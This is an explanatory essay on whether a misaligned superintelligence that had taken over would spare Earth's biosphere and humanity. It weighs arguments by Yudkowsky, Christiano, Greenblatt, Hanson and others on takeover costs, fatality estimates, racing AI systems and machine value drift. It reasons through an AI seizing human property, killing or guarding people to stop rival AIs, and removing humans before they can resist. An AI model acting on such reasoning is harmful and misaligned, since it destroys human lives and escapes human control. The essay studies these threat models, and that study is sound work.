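Both sides of this dispute agree that a superintelligence that could collect the rest of the Sun's light would lose only a tiny share of its energy by leaving the Earth alone. They also agree that one that cared nothing for living things would not give up even that share, because it would get nothing in return. They disagree about whether a misaligned AI would be that indifferent, and about what it would do if it cared slightly.

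### A gap in the swarm

A Dyson swarm could leave a gap through which sunlight reached the Earth. In *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth*, Yudkowsky calculates that the gap would reduce the builder's energy income by a fraction of 4.5 × 10^-10. The same fraction of $170 billion, his figure for the fortune of the French businessman Bernard Arnault, is $77. Arnault could easily spare $77, but he doesn't send it to everyone who would like it. Likewise, a superintelligence's wealth would not in itself give it a reason to leave the gap.

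Readers objected that Arnault has given about $100 million to charity, more than a million times the $77 in Yudkowsky's comparison. The comparison is consistent with this because it concerns only money for goals that Arnault does not share. If Arnault gave $77 each to causes picked at random, he would run out of money after about two billion of them, so most conceivable causes would get nothing.

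Humans would have a stronger claim than a random cause, though, because they would be asking a machine they had made to let them keep something they already have. One reader replied in the voice of a future AI, complaining that a long line of earlier AI systems had just as good a claim, and that humans had never set aside Africa for wild primates. That is a fair criticism of how humans treat other primates. But people have set aside some parks, often on land that was worth little to them, and a superintelligence that could use the rest of the solar system might see the Earth the same way.

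Soares argues that an indifferent AI would harvest both the Sun and the biosphere. In *But why would the AI kill us*, he adds a second motive for killing humans, which is that people who had built one superintelligence could build another that might be a serious rival. He thinks it would be easier to take humans apart than to watch them forever. Shulman replied in the comments that an AI could assign several superintelligent guards to every human, since running them would take little energy compared with feeding the human. That seems right for an AI already in secure control, but less so for one in the middle of a takeover. In either case, this motive applies only to people and gives the AI no reason to destroy forests.

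### Could humans pay for their sunlight?

If the AI would not give the sunlight away, humans might try to buy it. People who expect this often appeal to comparative advantage, the economic principle that two parties can both gain from trade even if one is better at producing everything. Yudkowsky illustrates it with two imaginary countries that each want 30 hot dogs and 30 buns.

| Country | Hours to make 10 hot dogs | Hours to make 15 buns | Total hours without trade | Total hours with trade |
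|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freedonia | 6 | 4 | 26 | 25 |
| Sylvania | 10 | 10 | 50 | 45 |

Sylvania makes both hot dogs and buns more slowly than Freedonia does. But if Sylvania makes only hot dogs and trades 15 of them for 30 of Freedonia's buns, both countries save time. A superintelligence that was better than humans at everything might therefore still gain by buying some of their work.

The principle compares trading with not trading, and leaves out the option of Freedonia invading Sylvania and using the land itself. *Why comparative advantage does not help horses* (2024) points out that nobody needs to pay people they can force to work, or whose resources they can take. Horses could still do useful work after the car arrived, but it was often worth less than their hay. Soares notes that the horses that remain are there because some people enjoy having them around.

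Humans could be in the same position. Feeding one person takes about 2,000 square metres of cropland. Binder's solar film on that plot would deliver an average of 80 kilowatts, enough to run 4,000 computers that were each as efficient as a human brain. To keep the land, the person would have to offer something worth more to the AI than the work of those computers. *On comparative advantage and AGI* argues more generally that someone may always buy human labour at some price, but that the price need not be enough to live on.

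*AGI will not make labor worthless* disputes the comparison with horses. It argues that humans and AI systems are far from perfect substitutes, so they can specialize and trade, and that the humans who own the AIs will spend their gains on things other humans make. This could well hold in an economy where people own the machines and courts protect property. It would not hold after a takeover, because the AI could take anything people owned.

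*Comparative and absolute advantage in AI* makes the same point about any AI that could profit by seizing what people own. Comparative advantage leads the AI to trade with people whose property is already protected, but it doesn't protect that property. Suppose an AI could get 50,000 times as much value by using someone's resources itself as it gets by trading with them. If it would lose only the trade when a theft failed, attempting the theft would be worth more on average than trading whenever the chance of success was better than one in 50,000.

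An AI that tried to take the Earth and failed could lose much more than it would by sparing it. One commenter on Yudkowsky's essay pointed out that people fight when somebody tries to kill them, that other agents may distrust a killer, and that the atoms in a human body are easy to find elsewhere. He concluded that a rational AI might well prefer to trade. His argument is convincing about bodies, but the land and sunlight that eight billion people use are worth far more than the atoms in their bodies. Human resistance would also matter less as the AI grew stronger.

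### A month or a year

Christiano accepted that a wholly indifferent AI would take everything. In his reply to Soares, he guessed that the AI would gain between a billionth and a trillionth of its resources by killing people. Nearly all of this gain would come from saving time. An industry that grew as fast as possible would wreck the human habitat, and he guessed that keeping the Earth livable would slow it down by "more like a month than a year".

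He argued that with so little at stake, even a very faint preference for or against humans would decide the matter. Humanity as a whole would pay a trillionth of its income, about $100 a year, for many things that few people care much about. His examples include helping aliens, treating fictional characters well, and respecting gods that people are fairly sure don't exist.

The philosopher Toby Ord has calculated how fast delay puts galaxies out of reach, and we can use his figure to check Christiano's guess. The galaxies that a probe leaving the Earth now could ever reach make up the reachable universe. According to Ord (2021), in *The Edges of Our Universe*, a signal sent today at the speed of light could eventually reach anything within 16.5 billion light-years, and this distance shrinks by about one light-year a year. Volume grows with the cube of the radius, so the share lost each year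 is about

3 × (1 / 16.5 billion) ≈ 1 / 5.5 billion

Ord puts the loss from a year's delay at one part in five billion, or about three galaxies out of 20 billion. A month's delay would then lose one part in 60 billion. Christiano's range includes the loss from any delay between two days and five years. Even a delay of 15 years, about as long as it might take to cover the land with solar farms like today's, would lose only three billionths of the total. Slower probes would reach fewer galaxies, but Ord finds that they would lose much the same share of them by waiting. He assumes that the expansion of the universe will keep accelerating, as the standard theory predicts.

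Ord's numbers also show that the $77 figure is wrong for an AI that could leave the solar system. The reachable universe contains at least 10^21 stars, so leaving a gap for Earth in the swarm around one of them would lose less than one part in 10^30 of their light. Setting out a month late would lose more than 10^19 times as much as the gap. Such an AI would hardly notice the missing sunlight, but it might care about the delay.

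Whether one part in 60 billion is a small loss depends on whether we measure it in relative or absolute terms. In *The Precipice* (2020), his book on threats to humanity's future, Ord argues that the relative loss is what matters. In absolute terms, the loss is a quarter of a galaxy, or more than ten billion stars even on his lowest count. Like Bostrom's case for putting safety before speed, Ord's argument shows only that a machine would lose little by delaying, not that it should delay for our sake.

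A delay would matter little only to a patient AI. One that valued everything 1% less for each year it had to wait would lose about 0.08% of the total value by waiting a month, 50 million times Ord's figure. An AI racing against others could also lose a great deal by falling a month behind. At first, the Earth would be nearly all the AI had. A system with a project to finish in the next decade would have little interest in distant galaxies, so giving up the Earth's land might deprive it of a large part of what it could use in time.

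Soares allowed that an AI might care slightly about something like humans, but he expected it to replace them with an improved imitation, as people who set out to preserve nature might alter it to end the suffering of wild animals. He also argued that making an AI care even a tiny bit, in a way that lasts as it grows more capable, is almost as hard as aligning it completely. Christiano answered that preferences form in messy ways, and that nobody understands AI psychology well enough to predict total indifference with confidence. He put the chance of billions of deaths after a takeover at about 50%, rather than 99%.

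Christiano gives good reasons not to be sure of the worst outcome. His arguments are weaker support for expecting the biosphere to survive, because most of his examples are about an AI that cares for humans, and such an AI could keep humans alive with fewer resources than it would need to preserve the whole planet.

### People without a biosphere

The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt ranks those options by how much the AI would have to give up in *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (2025). It would give up the most by preserving the Earth, and less by putting people in shelters while industry boiled the oceans and destroyed everything outside. It would give up the least by scanning people's brains and keeping them as uploaded minds, which are software copies that could run on a computer.

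| What the AI keeps | What happens to the biosphere | Greenblatt's estimate of the cost | Equivalent at Ord's rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Earth as it is | Survives | Probably less than a year's delay, and less than three years | Up to 0.6 billionths of all resources |
| People in shelters | May be destroyed | Probably less than a month's delay | Up to 17 trillionths |
| Uploaded minds | May be destroyed | About a trillionth of all resources, or less | Less than two days' delay |

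Greenblatt later wrote that scanning everyone might take about as long as sheltering them, so the difference between the two options may be small. But if an AI's only goal is to keep people alive, preserving the Earth could take many times more resources than that goal requires.

Human bodies need about 0.8 TW in total. Even if food were made in factories and only 1% of the power used ended up in people's bodies, feeding everyone would take 80 TW, about one part in 2,000 of the sunlight that reaches the Earth. So an AI could keep all of humanity alive and still take almost all the light from the forests and oceans.

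Greenblatt also estimates how many people would die if misaligned AI systems took over, by which he means that they seized effectively all power without buying it through deals that they largely kept. He expects about half of all people to die on average, and gives a 25% chance of extinction. He considers three causes:

| Cause | Chance that it kills everyone | Other deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Industrial expansion | 15% | A 25% chance that a large share of people die, including the cases of extinction |
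| The takeover itself | About 5% | On average, 25% of people, if industry has not killed everyone |
| An AI that wants to kill people | 4% | An 8% chance of many deaths, including the cases of extinction |

For industrial expansion, he starts with an 85% chance that the AI has at least a small motive to keep humans alive, and a 20% chance that a small motive isn't enough. Multiplying 0.85 by 0.8 gives a 68% chance that a small motive exists and saves people. He then adjusts for a roughly 30% chance that the AI cares much more than that, and for the chance that it doesn't want to build so fast.

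A small motive to spare the Earth might not be enough if the AI was impatient, was racing against others, or never got around to acting on it. Greenblatt observes that human organizations are bad at pursuing very minor goals unrelated to their main work, even when those goals would take few resources. But he thinks an impatient AI is less likely to take over, because it would care less about a distant reward and be more willing to accept a deal from humans.

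Greenblatt calls his notes "pretty low-effort", and all these numbers are his judgements, not measurements. In a later comment, after further reflection, he raised the chance that industrial expansion would kill more than half of all people from about 25% to about 35%. The estimates assume that a takeover has happened, so someone who thought a takeover had a one in five chance would put the overall risk of extinction from this cause at 5%.

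Greenblatt puts the chance that humans avoid extinction at 75%, but he gives no figure for the loss of the biosphere, and we can't infer one from human survival or deaths. He counts people in shelters and people who agreed to be uploaded as survivors, so humans could survive by his definition even if the biosphere didn't. An AI could also kill everyone with an engineered virus and leave the forests standing.

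### How small is slight caring?

A commenter on Greenblatt's notes objected that an AI that cared slightly about the Earth would not necessarily spend a slight share of its resources on it. If he valued a peach at $5 and an apple at five cents, he would buy only peaches, rather than an apple once in every hundred purchases. Similarly, an AI might like the Earth a little but like an extra galaxy more, and so choose the galaxy every time.

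Suppose an AI scores outcomes by counting the galaxies it will fill and adding a bonus *v* if the Earth survives. Suppose also that sparing the Earth would delay it by a year, so that it fills three fewer galaxies. It would then spare the Earth only if *v* is greater than 3. If it valued the Earth as much as an entire galaxy (*v* = 1), it would still destroy the Earth.

Greenblatt replied that an AI that cared slightly, in his sense, would give up a billionth or a trillionth of its resources for humans, however much that turned out to be. A billionth of the reachable universe is 20 galaxies, easily more than the AI would lose by delaying for a year. A trillionth is a fiftieth of a galaxy, about what it would lose by delaying for only two days. So an AI at the lower end of his range might upload people, but probably wouldn't preserve the Earth.

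He agreed that an AI concerned only with the final arrangement of matter would have no reason to keep humans, who happened to be using the matter first. But he thinks minds often care about more than that. Even people who want to do the most good possible would probably not kill everyone on Earth to gain another galaxy, or kill aliens to take their planet when they would give up so little by leaving the aliens alone.

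An AI could spare the Earth out of a weak motive, but that doesn't tell us how likely training is to produce one. Humans evolved in small groups and learned to respect neighbours who could hit back. Developers instead train AI systems to refuse to harm people, and a refusal to kill can work as a rule that holds however much the AI would gain by breaking it. Nobody knows whether such a rule would survive in a system misaligned enough to take over.

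An AI also can't give up a small share of its resources for every cause, since giving a billionth to each of a billion causes would leave it with nothing. Another commenter argued that the AI might care equally about us and a vast number of other things, so that a few weeks' delay would outweigh our share. The AI would need some special reason to spare the Earth, perhaps that humans fill its training data or that life on Earth already exists.

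An AI that cared about the Earth might still not protect the people on it. The commenter who gave the example of peaches and apples listed several goals that an AI might have there, including making the planet beautiful, filling it with intelligent life and curing cancer. It might pursue any of these in a way that killed everyone. It could also decide that whales and chimpanzees mattered as much as people. One reader thought that a rescue would then take far more resources, because wild animals depend on each other and on their habitats in ways that are hard to untangle. But leaving the biosphere alone might be the simplest way for such an AI to protect them.

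### A higher estimate

The researcher John Clark Levin expects a takeover to kill a larger share of people than Greenblatt does. He puts expected deaths at around 89%, mainly because he thinks outcomes in which about half of humanity dies are unlikely. People who saw that the oceans were about to boil would fight desperately and might stop the AI before it became too strong. If they failed, it would have good reason to kill them all, because survivors would remain a threat.

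Levin also argues that societies tend to hold up under attack until their defences fail, and then lose people very quickly. An army can protect civilians from a massacre until the enemy defeats it, and hospitals can keep deaths low in an epidemic until they are full. He compares this to airliner accidents. Most kill nobody, but about half of the fatal ones kill everyone on board. He also doubts that the AI would calmly weigh up galaxies, because current AI systems that defy people often do so in a confused or malicious state.

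He gives a 29% chance that superintelligence kills everyone or leaves only a few people in zoo-like conditions, an 8% chance that it kills between 1% and 99% of people, and a 63% chance that it kills fewer than 1%. These figures include worlds where no takeover happens. One can get 89% from them by counting only the first two groups as takeovers, and assuming that half of the people die on average in the second:

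(29 + 4) / (29 + 8) ≈ 89%

If Levin reached it that way, the calculation leaves out takeovers that kill hardly anyone. If these made up a fifth of the outcomes in his last group, expected deaths would fall to about 67%. Part of his disagreement with Greenblatt may therefore be about which outcomes count as takeovers.

Levin's point about resistance also matters for the biosphere. An AI that planned to cover the Earth would have more reason to remove people first, while one that built in the deserts or on the Moon would give them less cause to fight. A superintelligence still unsure of winning might therefore leave most of the planet alone, but it would no longer have that reason once it was sure.

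### Science, buyers and witnesses

An AI might also spare the Earth because it was useful. Life here has evolved for about four billion years, and nobody has found life anywhere else. A superintelligence that wanted to understand biology, or to predict what aliens might be like, could learn a lot from studying it. Shulman mentions scientific value as one of the reasons to spare the Earth that the argument about indifference leaves out.

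But much of that value is information, which the AI could record before it destroyed the source. If there are ten million species, averaging a billion letters of DNA each, their genomes would fit into about 2.5 petabytes, which a few racks of present-day disks can hold. Genomes don't record how a forest works, so a careful scientist would want to study living ecosystems for some time. The scientific motive would be strong at first but weaken as the AI learned more. The AI might also want to experiment on the biosphere, or find simulations of it more useful. One commenter on Yudkowsky's essay imagined an AI that preserved humanity only as a low-resource simulation of the year 1999.

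The AI might also spare us because someone else offered it something in return. If it met aliens who cared about humans, it could trade with them. Greenblatt also considers acausal trade, in which two parties that can never communicate each do what the other wants because each predicts that the other will do the same. For example, humans in a universe where AI had turned out well might reward AI systems there that had other goals, if those humans predicted that similar systems elsewhere would spare their own humans.

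Greenblatt later estimated about a 35% chance that an AI would care enough by itself to use more than a ten-billionth of its resources to keep humans alive. He gave a 75% chance that trade would be enough of a motive, provided that the AI cared about this kind of trade and nobody offered more for a different outcome. If both conditions held and the two chances were independent, there would be an 84% chance of at least one motive. But he agreed that they are not independent, since both estimates would be lower if humans turned out not to care about rescuing other humans in this way.

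Soares finds this unconvincing because the buyers would still have to give up resources that they could use for countless other things. Even a willing buyer might not save the Earth. One commenter on Greenblatt's notes argued that an AI that didn't yet know who the buyers were should store human minds, because it could sell them to the widest range of customers and rebuild a solar system later if anyone wanted one. It could also store genomes. Only a buyer who insisted on the original, living planet would give it a reason to leave the Earth alone.

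The AI might also worry about what others would think. One reader of Yudkowsky's essay suggested asking whether Arnault would kill his mother for $77 if other billionaires would find out. An AI that destroyed its makers might look like a dangerous partner to any other superintelligence it later met. Sparing them would take few resources and would show that it could be trusted. The AI might need millions of years to be sure that nobody was watching. Others replied that an alien AI might think no worse of it for killing humans than for breaking rocks, since humans would be too weak to bargain with.

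Because the AI would lose so little by waiting, even a remote possibility of punishment could matter. By Ord's figure, an AI that wanted only galaxies would accept a year's delay if sparing the Earth cut its risk of losing everything by more than one part in five billion. But by the same calculation, it would do better to kill people or keep them under guard if, left alone, they had more than that chance of building a rival that defeated it. Nobody can estimate either risk to within one part in five billion, so this kind of caution could lead the AI to protect the Earth or to destroy it.

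## Could competition cover the Earth without anyone wanting it?

An AI with no rivals would lose almost nothing by accepting a month's delay to keep the Earth alive. In a race, that delay could put it far behind, because its rivals would go on growing while it held back. Two systems that both preferred a living Earth might therefore destroy it anyway.

Suppose two AI systems, A and B, have equally large industries that double in size every month. Sparing the Earth delays a system's growth by a month, as Christiano guessed, and the Earth survives only if both systems spare it. They end up dividing the reachable universe in proportion to the size of their industries. Each system scores one point for every per cent of the universe it gets, plus ten points if the Earth survives.

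| | B spares the Earth | B covers the Earth |
|---|---|---|
| A spares the Earth | A 60, B 60 | A 33, B 67 |
| A covers the Earth | A 67, B 33 | A 50, B 50 |

If both hold back, together they lose about one part in 60 billion of the universe, too little to show in the table. But if only A holds back, B's industry becomes twice as large as A's and takes two thirds of everything. Each therefore scores more by covering the Earth, whatever the other does. In this prisoner's dilemma, they end up with 50 points each when they could have had 60 by holding back.

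Caring more about the Earth would help only if A also trusted B. If a living Earth is worth *v* points to A, A does better to spare it if A thinks the chance that B will spare it too is above 16.7/*v*. That threshold is about 83% if *v* is 20 and about one in three if *v* is 50.

The growth rate matters as much as the systems' values. If industries doubled once a year, a month's delay would lower A's share from 50% to 48.6%. If they doubled every 16 days, the same delay would lower it to 21%. In the slower case, with the Earth still worth ten points to A, A would spare it if it thought B had even a 15% chance of sparing it too. More rivals also make the Earth less likely to be spared, because any one of them could ruin it. If each of 20 systems independently had a 95% chance of holding back, the chance that all of them did would be only 36%.

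Christiano thinks this kind of conflict is the most likely reason for humanity to die after an AI takeover. In his comments on *But why would the AI kill us*, he says that going a few days faster gains a whole society little but can win one competitor a much larger share. In the example, though, a two-day lead is worth only about one extra point. His claim holds only if a small lead decides nearly everything, as in a war or a race in which each star belongs to whoever reaches it first. Soares replied that he doesn't expect long fights over resources, because he thinks a single AI could quickly gain a decisive advantage. If he is right, the race would end too soon to do much of the damage, and the Earth's fate would depend on what the winner wanted.

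### Can anyone afford to grow slowly?

Countries could face the same problem. Binder estimates that a fully automated economy could double its output roughly every year, and he discusses why competition makes restraint unstable in his interview with Moorhouse. If a country started with 1% of the world's output and doubled it every year, while everyone else held back and grew by 3% a year, it would overtake the rest of the world combined in about seven years.

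Whether the slower countries could live with this depends on what the fast one could do to them. Forethought's *When will AI transform the physical world?* raises the possibility that a country with twice a rival's GDP could have a 30-year lead in technology, enough for military dominance. But a larger economy doesn't always bring dominance. South Korea's is more than 50 times as large as North Korea's, and the North survives, partly because a war would do the South terrible damage. Countries could keep growing slowly unless falling behind meant losing their independence or land. Nuclear weapons might prevent that for a while, though a country with several decades' lead in technology might find a way to disable them.

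### Selection for speed

Competition can also drive expansion without anyone making a strategic choice. If some groups expand faster than others, the fast ones will eventually make up most of the frontier, even if most groups began with other priorities. In *Burning the Cosmic Commons* (1998), the economist Robin Hanson applied this to the settlement of space. He assumes that nobody can enforce property rights in unclaimed stars, so each goes to whoever lands first. He also assumes that colonists differ in their values, that colonies are free to act on them, and that the process lasts long enough for selection to work.

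Suppose each colony launches enough probes for ten of them to survive and found new colonies. A colony that left earlier, with fewer resources, might have only two survivors, but its descendants would still multiply, and they would be ahead of everyone else. Others could then overtake them by leaving earlier still. The process stops when, on average, only one probe from each colony survives. In Hanson's model, colonists at the edge end up maximizing

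*x*/*T*, subject to *R*/(*CA*) ≥ 1

where *x* is the distance a probe flies, *T* is the time from one landing to the next, *R* is what the colony has gathered by launch, *C* is what each probe uses up, and *A* is the number of probes needed for one to survive. Nothing in the formula rewards a colony for leaving a living planet alone.

Hanson compares the result to a wildfire that burns the kindling but leaves "slow-burning trunks mostly untouched". Colonists in a hurry would take what supports rapid growth and move on, so they might never collect most of a star's light. That conclusion looks weaker if Armstrong and Sandberg are right that machines could build a Dyson swarm in a few decades, since a flight between stars could take longer.

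The most worrying result for the Earth is that, in two cases Hanson could analyse, colonists do best to delay their first departure until growth at home slows down. An industry under this kind of selection would then use up whatever supported fast growth on Earth and in the rest of the solar system before it sent anything to the stars.

The model has large gaps, and Hanson admits several, including the possibility that colonies might coordinate or enforce property rights. Wei Dai, a computer engineer, asked him whether the pressure would apply only at the borders of each region, leaving the interior alone. Hanson answered in *Re: Burning the Cosmic Commons* (1998) that he doubted the interior would stay untouched for long, but that someone would have to model it. *Space races* raises a different objection. If probes fly straight from the solar system to distant galaxies, there are few generations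 of colonists, so selection has little time to change what they want.

On Earth, selection would probably act over even fewer generations, but each could be much shorter. Hanson (2008) says in *Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier* that the outcome will depend on how strongly our descendants coordinate during a crucial era. He notes that genes cooperate within a body and creatures within a tribe, but that they mostly compete on larger scales.

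### Outbid for a field

Competition could cover the farmland through ordinary business, without war or space travel. Andrew Critch, an AI researcher at Berkeley, and Jacob Tsimerman, a mathematician in Toronto, describe one such scenario in *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (2025). They sort the ways AI could lead to the death of almost everyone by who, if anyone, intended to kill, and this scenario is their example of an extinction that nobody planned.

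The scenario begins with language models that handle business correspondence and with household robots that people come to think of as friends. Some countries give robots legal rights. From 2030, robots work as legal persons, giving their earnings to charity and paying small dividends to their makers. They soon do nearly all the work. Humans become a small minority of consumers and then of voters. In one region after another, solar panels and other infrastructure for machines become more profitable than crops. People protest, but they have neither money nor votes. Some turn to violence, and machines kill them "as pests". Most of the rest starve within a few years.

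Critch and Tsimerman offer this as something to avoid, not as a forecast, and their dates look much too early. The economics of the field is easier to check. Binder's solar film on the 2,000 square metres that feed one person would produce about 700,000 kilowatt-hours a year. At two cents each, they would be worth $14,000, while the same ground would grow about $150 worth of wheat. Ignoring the cost of the film, the price of electricity could fall by a factor of 90 before wheat paid better. Most wheat fields are safe today because nobody wants to buy that much electricity.

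People could still eat if they kept some of the income. Making everyone's food in factories would take 80 TW, a little over 1% of what panels on all the land could supply. Shareholders, pensioners and governments that taxed the machines could easily buy that much. The scenario is deadly because people lose their property and their political power at the same time. Plankton and trees have no income, so even a rich humanity would have to decide to spend money on keeping them.

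### Would the hardware win in the end?

Forrest Landry, a systems theorist, thinks competition would destroy the biosphere even if a single AI ruled the world and meant well. Remmelt Ellen sets out Landry's argument, called "substrate-needs convergence", in *The Control Problem*. The competitors in this argument are the AI's own chips, programs, robots and factories, which constantly wear out and need replacing. Parts that happen to affect the world in ways that help them persist and multiply will become more common, whether or not any program has that goal.

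*What if Alignment is Not Enough?* breaks this into nine steps. No system can foresee all the effects of its own actions, least of all one that keeps rebuilding itself, so some new parts will promote growth more than the system intended, and selection will favour those parts. The system can suppress some of them, as an immune system destroys most cells that turn cancerous, but Landry and Ellen claim that it can never have enough control to suppress them all permanently. Machines and living things need different conditions, so the growing machinery eventually makes the planet uninhabitable. The introduction to *Substrate Needs Convergence*, a series of posts on the theory, concludes that the only safe choice is not to build such a system.

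Ellen illustrates those different conditions mainly with temperature. Silicon melts above 1,400 °C and computers run best in the cold, and a human body can't survive either extreme. But a furnace can be hot inside without heating its surroundings, and chip factories already operate in towns. The argument is more convincing for oxygen and water, which corrode machinery, so machines that nobody controlled might do better on a dry planet with no oxygen.

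Critics and defenders agree that the argument depends on the claim about control. One critic argues that people already run complicated systems with very few failures, by using backups and staying well within safe limits, and that a superintelligence should be better at this. Ellen replies that such methods work for designs that hardly change, such as aircraft software, but this machinery would keep learning and altering its own parts. Another defender cites the Boeing airliner that lost a door panel in flight despite procedures meant to prevent it.

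Each side seems right about a different kind of change. A 256-bit checksum (a short number calculated from a file to reveal damage) would miss about one in 10^77 random copying errors, so a careful AI could copy its designs for billions of years without accidental mutations. But a checksum can't be used to predict whether a deliberate improvement will have a bad side effect in 50 years. The AI would have to test its improvements thoroughly or make fewer of them.

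Other critics doubt that the process would be inevitable or quick. In the comments on *The Control Problem*, one notes that machines would have the rest of the solar system to use, and that India's Hindu majority has kept up a ban on eating cows for a very long time. Ellen answers that a whole population of machines could not decide to leave, any more than an invasive species in Australia could, and that even a few staying behind would be enough to end human civilization. This overlooks that machines wanting to keep such a ban could police the others. A commenter on another copy of *The Control Problem* expects one dominant AI that could keep steering the world well.

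Landry and Ellen say they have a proof, but Ellen's post leaves out the formal reasoning, and a reader who asked for it was told that people first had to understand the shape of the argument. Until they publish the proof in a form that others can check, it's hard to accept that control is impossible. The danger they describe is real for any plan that depends on a machine keeping the same values for thousands of years, but their argument gives little reason to expect solar panels over the forests this century.

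### What could hold the competitors back?

Property rights are the most familiar restraint. If courts protect owners, a builder has to buy every field, and people who love a forest can refuse to sell it. This works less well when a sale harms people other than the seller. Each farmer might get an excellent price, while the heat and lost rainfall affected everyone. Nobody owns the high seas, which lie more than 200 nautical miles from any coast and cover nearly half the Earth's surface. No country may claim them, but the law of the sea generally allows countries to build structures there. Critch and Tsimerman's farmers starve because property rights protect people only while they still own something.

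A treaty could protect the parts of the Earth that nobody owns. The Antarctic treaties have kept mining off an entire continent, though mining there would be so expensive that no one has had much reason to cheat. The temptation to break a ban on covering the oceans would be far stronger, but the ban would be easy to monitor, because nobody can hide a thousand square kilometres of solar panels from satellites.

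In the two-player example, a treaty can hold if each side can respond quickly enough. Suppose B notices that A has started to cover the Earth and immediately does the same. A has then lost its ten points for a living Earth and gained only a short lead. Cheating pays only if the lead gives A more than 60% of the universe, which takes an industry one and a half times as large as B's:

log₂(1.5) ≈ 0.58 doublings

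If industries double every year, B has seven months to respond, which is enough time for a diplomatic crisis and perhaps a few rounds of sanctions. If they double every month, it has about 18 days, and if they double every 16 days, it has nine. Governments rarely agree on anything in nine days, so a treaty in that case would need an automatic response, which can start a war by mistake. Treaties also fail if one side believes it can win outright before anybody reacts, or if it can build out of sight.

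AI systems might be able to make firmer promises than governments can. They could inspect each other's programs, or jointly build a third system to enforce the terms. If two rivals, A and B, each valued a living Earth at ten points, both would gain from a deal to preserve it. The deal would fail if A couldn't be sure that the program it inspected was the one B was really running, or if B had hidden copies elsewhere. Reliable promises also wouldn't protect the Earth if neither system cared about it, because the two could simply agree to divide the forests between them.

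A commenter on *Designing for Perpetual Control* suggests a reason AIs might protect humans. No AI can know how strong it will be in the distant future compared with the others, so each might want a rule that protects every individual, however weak, and such a rule could cover humans too. The commenter concedes that this works only if long-lasting individuals hold much of the power, and an AI economy might not consist of individuals at all. Ellen replies that machines would meet their own needs first, and that humans would die out before the machines attended to human needs. The AIs could also limit the rule to those above a level of ability that humans don't reach, much as human rights exclude chickens.

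Human resistance is strongest early on, when industry still needs workers, who can strike, and people still have votes, which they can use to stop a project at the planning stage. Even later, thin film spread over millions of square kilometres would be very easy to damage. Resistance gets harder once robots do the work, make repairs and guard the fences. Resistance in one country can also let another that has crushed its own protesters get ahead.

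### How far has it gone?

Data centres used about 485 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2025, about 17% more than in 2024. Much of it ran websites, video and business software rather than AI. Their average power use was 55 GW, about a three-millionth of the sunlight that reaches the Earth. If that kept growing by 17% a year, it would reach the 6 PW that panels on all the land could supply in roughly 75 years.

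Data centres take up very little land. Large new sites use roughly four square kilometres per gigawatt, so all the world's data centres would fit into a few hundred square kilometres. Solar farms cover much more. The world has nearly 3 TW of peak solar capacity. If about 60% of that is on the ground and each megawatt takes two hectares, solar farms cover about 36,000 square kilometres, slightly more than Belgium. That is about 0.02% of the Earth's land, and most of the electricity goes to homes and ordinary industry.

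Casey Handmer, who founded the solar fuel company Terraform Industries, estimates that a one-gigawatt data centre running on its own solar panels and batteries would need 20,000 acres, or 81 square kilometres. Powering all of today's data centres this way would take about 4,500 square kilometres, less than twice the area of Luxembourg.

Handmer still expects a strong economic push to cover the whole world, oceans included, because such a business could pay so much for land. By his figures, the complete site would cost about $60 billion, or $3 million an acre. Spending just 3% of that on land would allow a bid of about $100,000 an acre, while American cropland sells for around $6,000. He thinks covering the world would take about 20 years at current rates of progress. That seems too fast, because solar power would have to double every 15 months to reach 19 PW in that time, and in recent years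 it has doubled about every three years. At that pace, covering everything would take nearly 50 years, and it would happen only if someone wanted all the electricity.

Governments have begun to limit this kind of building. Singapore stopped approving new data centres in 2019 and resumed in 2022. In Ireland, data centres used about 14% of the country's electricity in 2021, and around the end of that year the grid operator stopped offering them new connections in the Dublin area. In 2024 Italy banned most ground-mounted solar panels on farmland. These limits work where they apply, but during Singapore's pause developers built across the strait in Johor, Malaysia, instead.

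None of this is much evidence about how a superintelligence would behave. Today's builders are companies that pay for their land, obey planning laws most of the time and stop when customers stop paying. A superintelligence might want computing for itself, and would then need no customers. We also can't tell from the growth curve whether expansion will stop, because at a three-millionth of the Earth's sunlight, an industry that will level off after three more doublings looks just like one that will never stop. Italy's ban isn't very reassuring either, since it has been tested only on companies that have to obey Italian courts.
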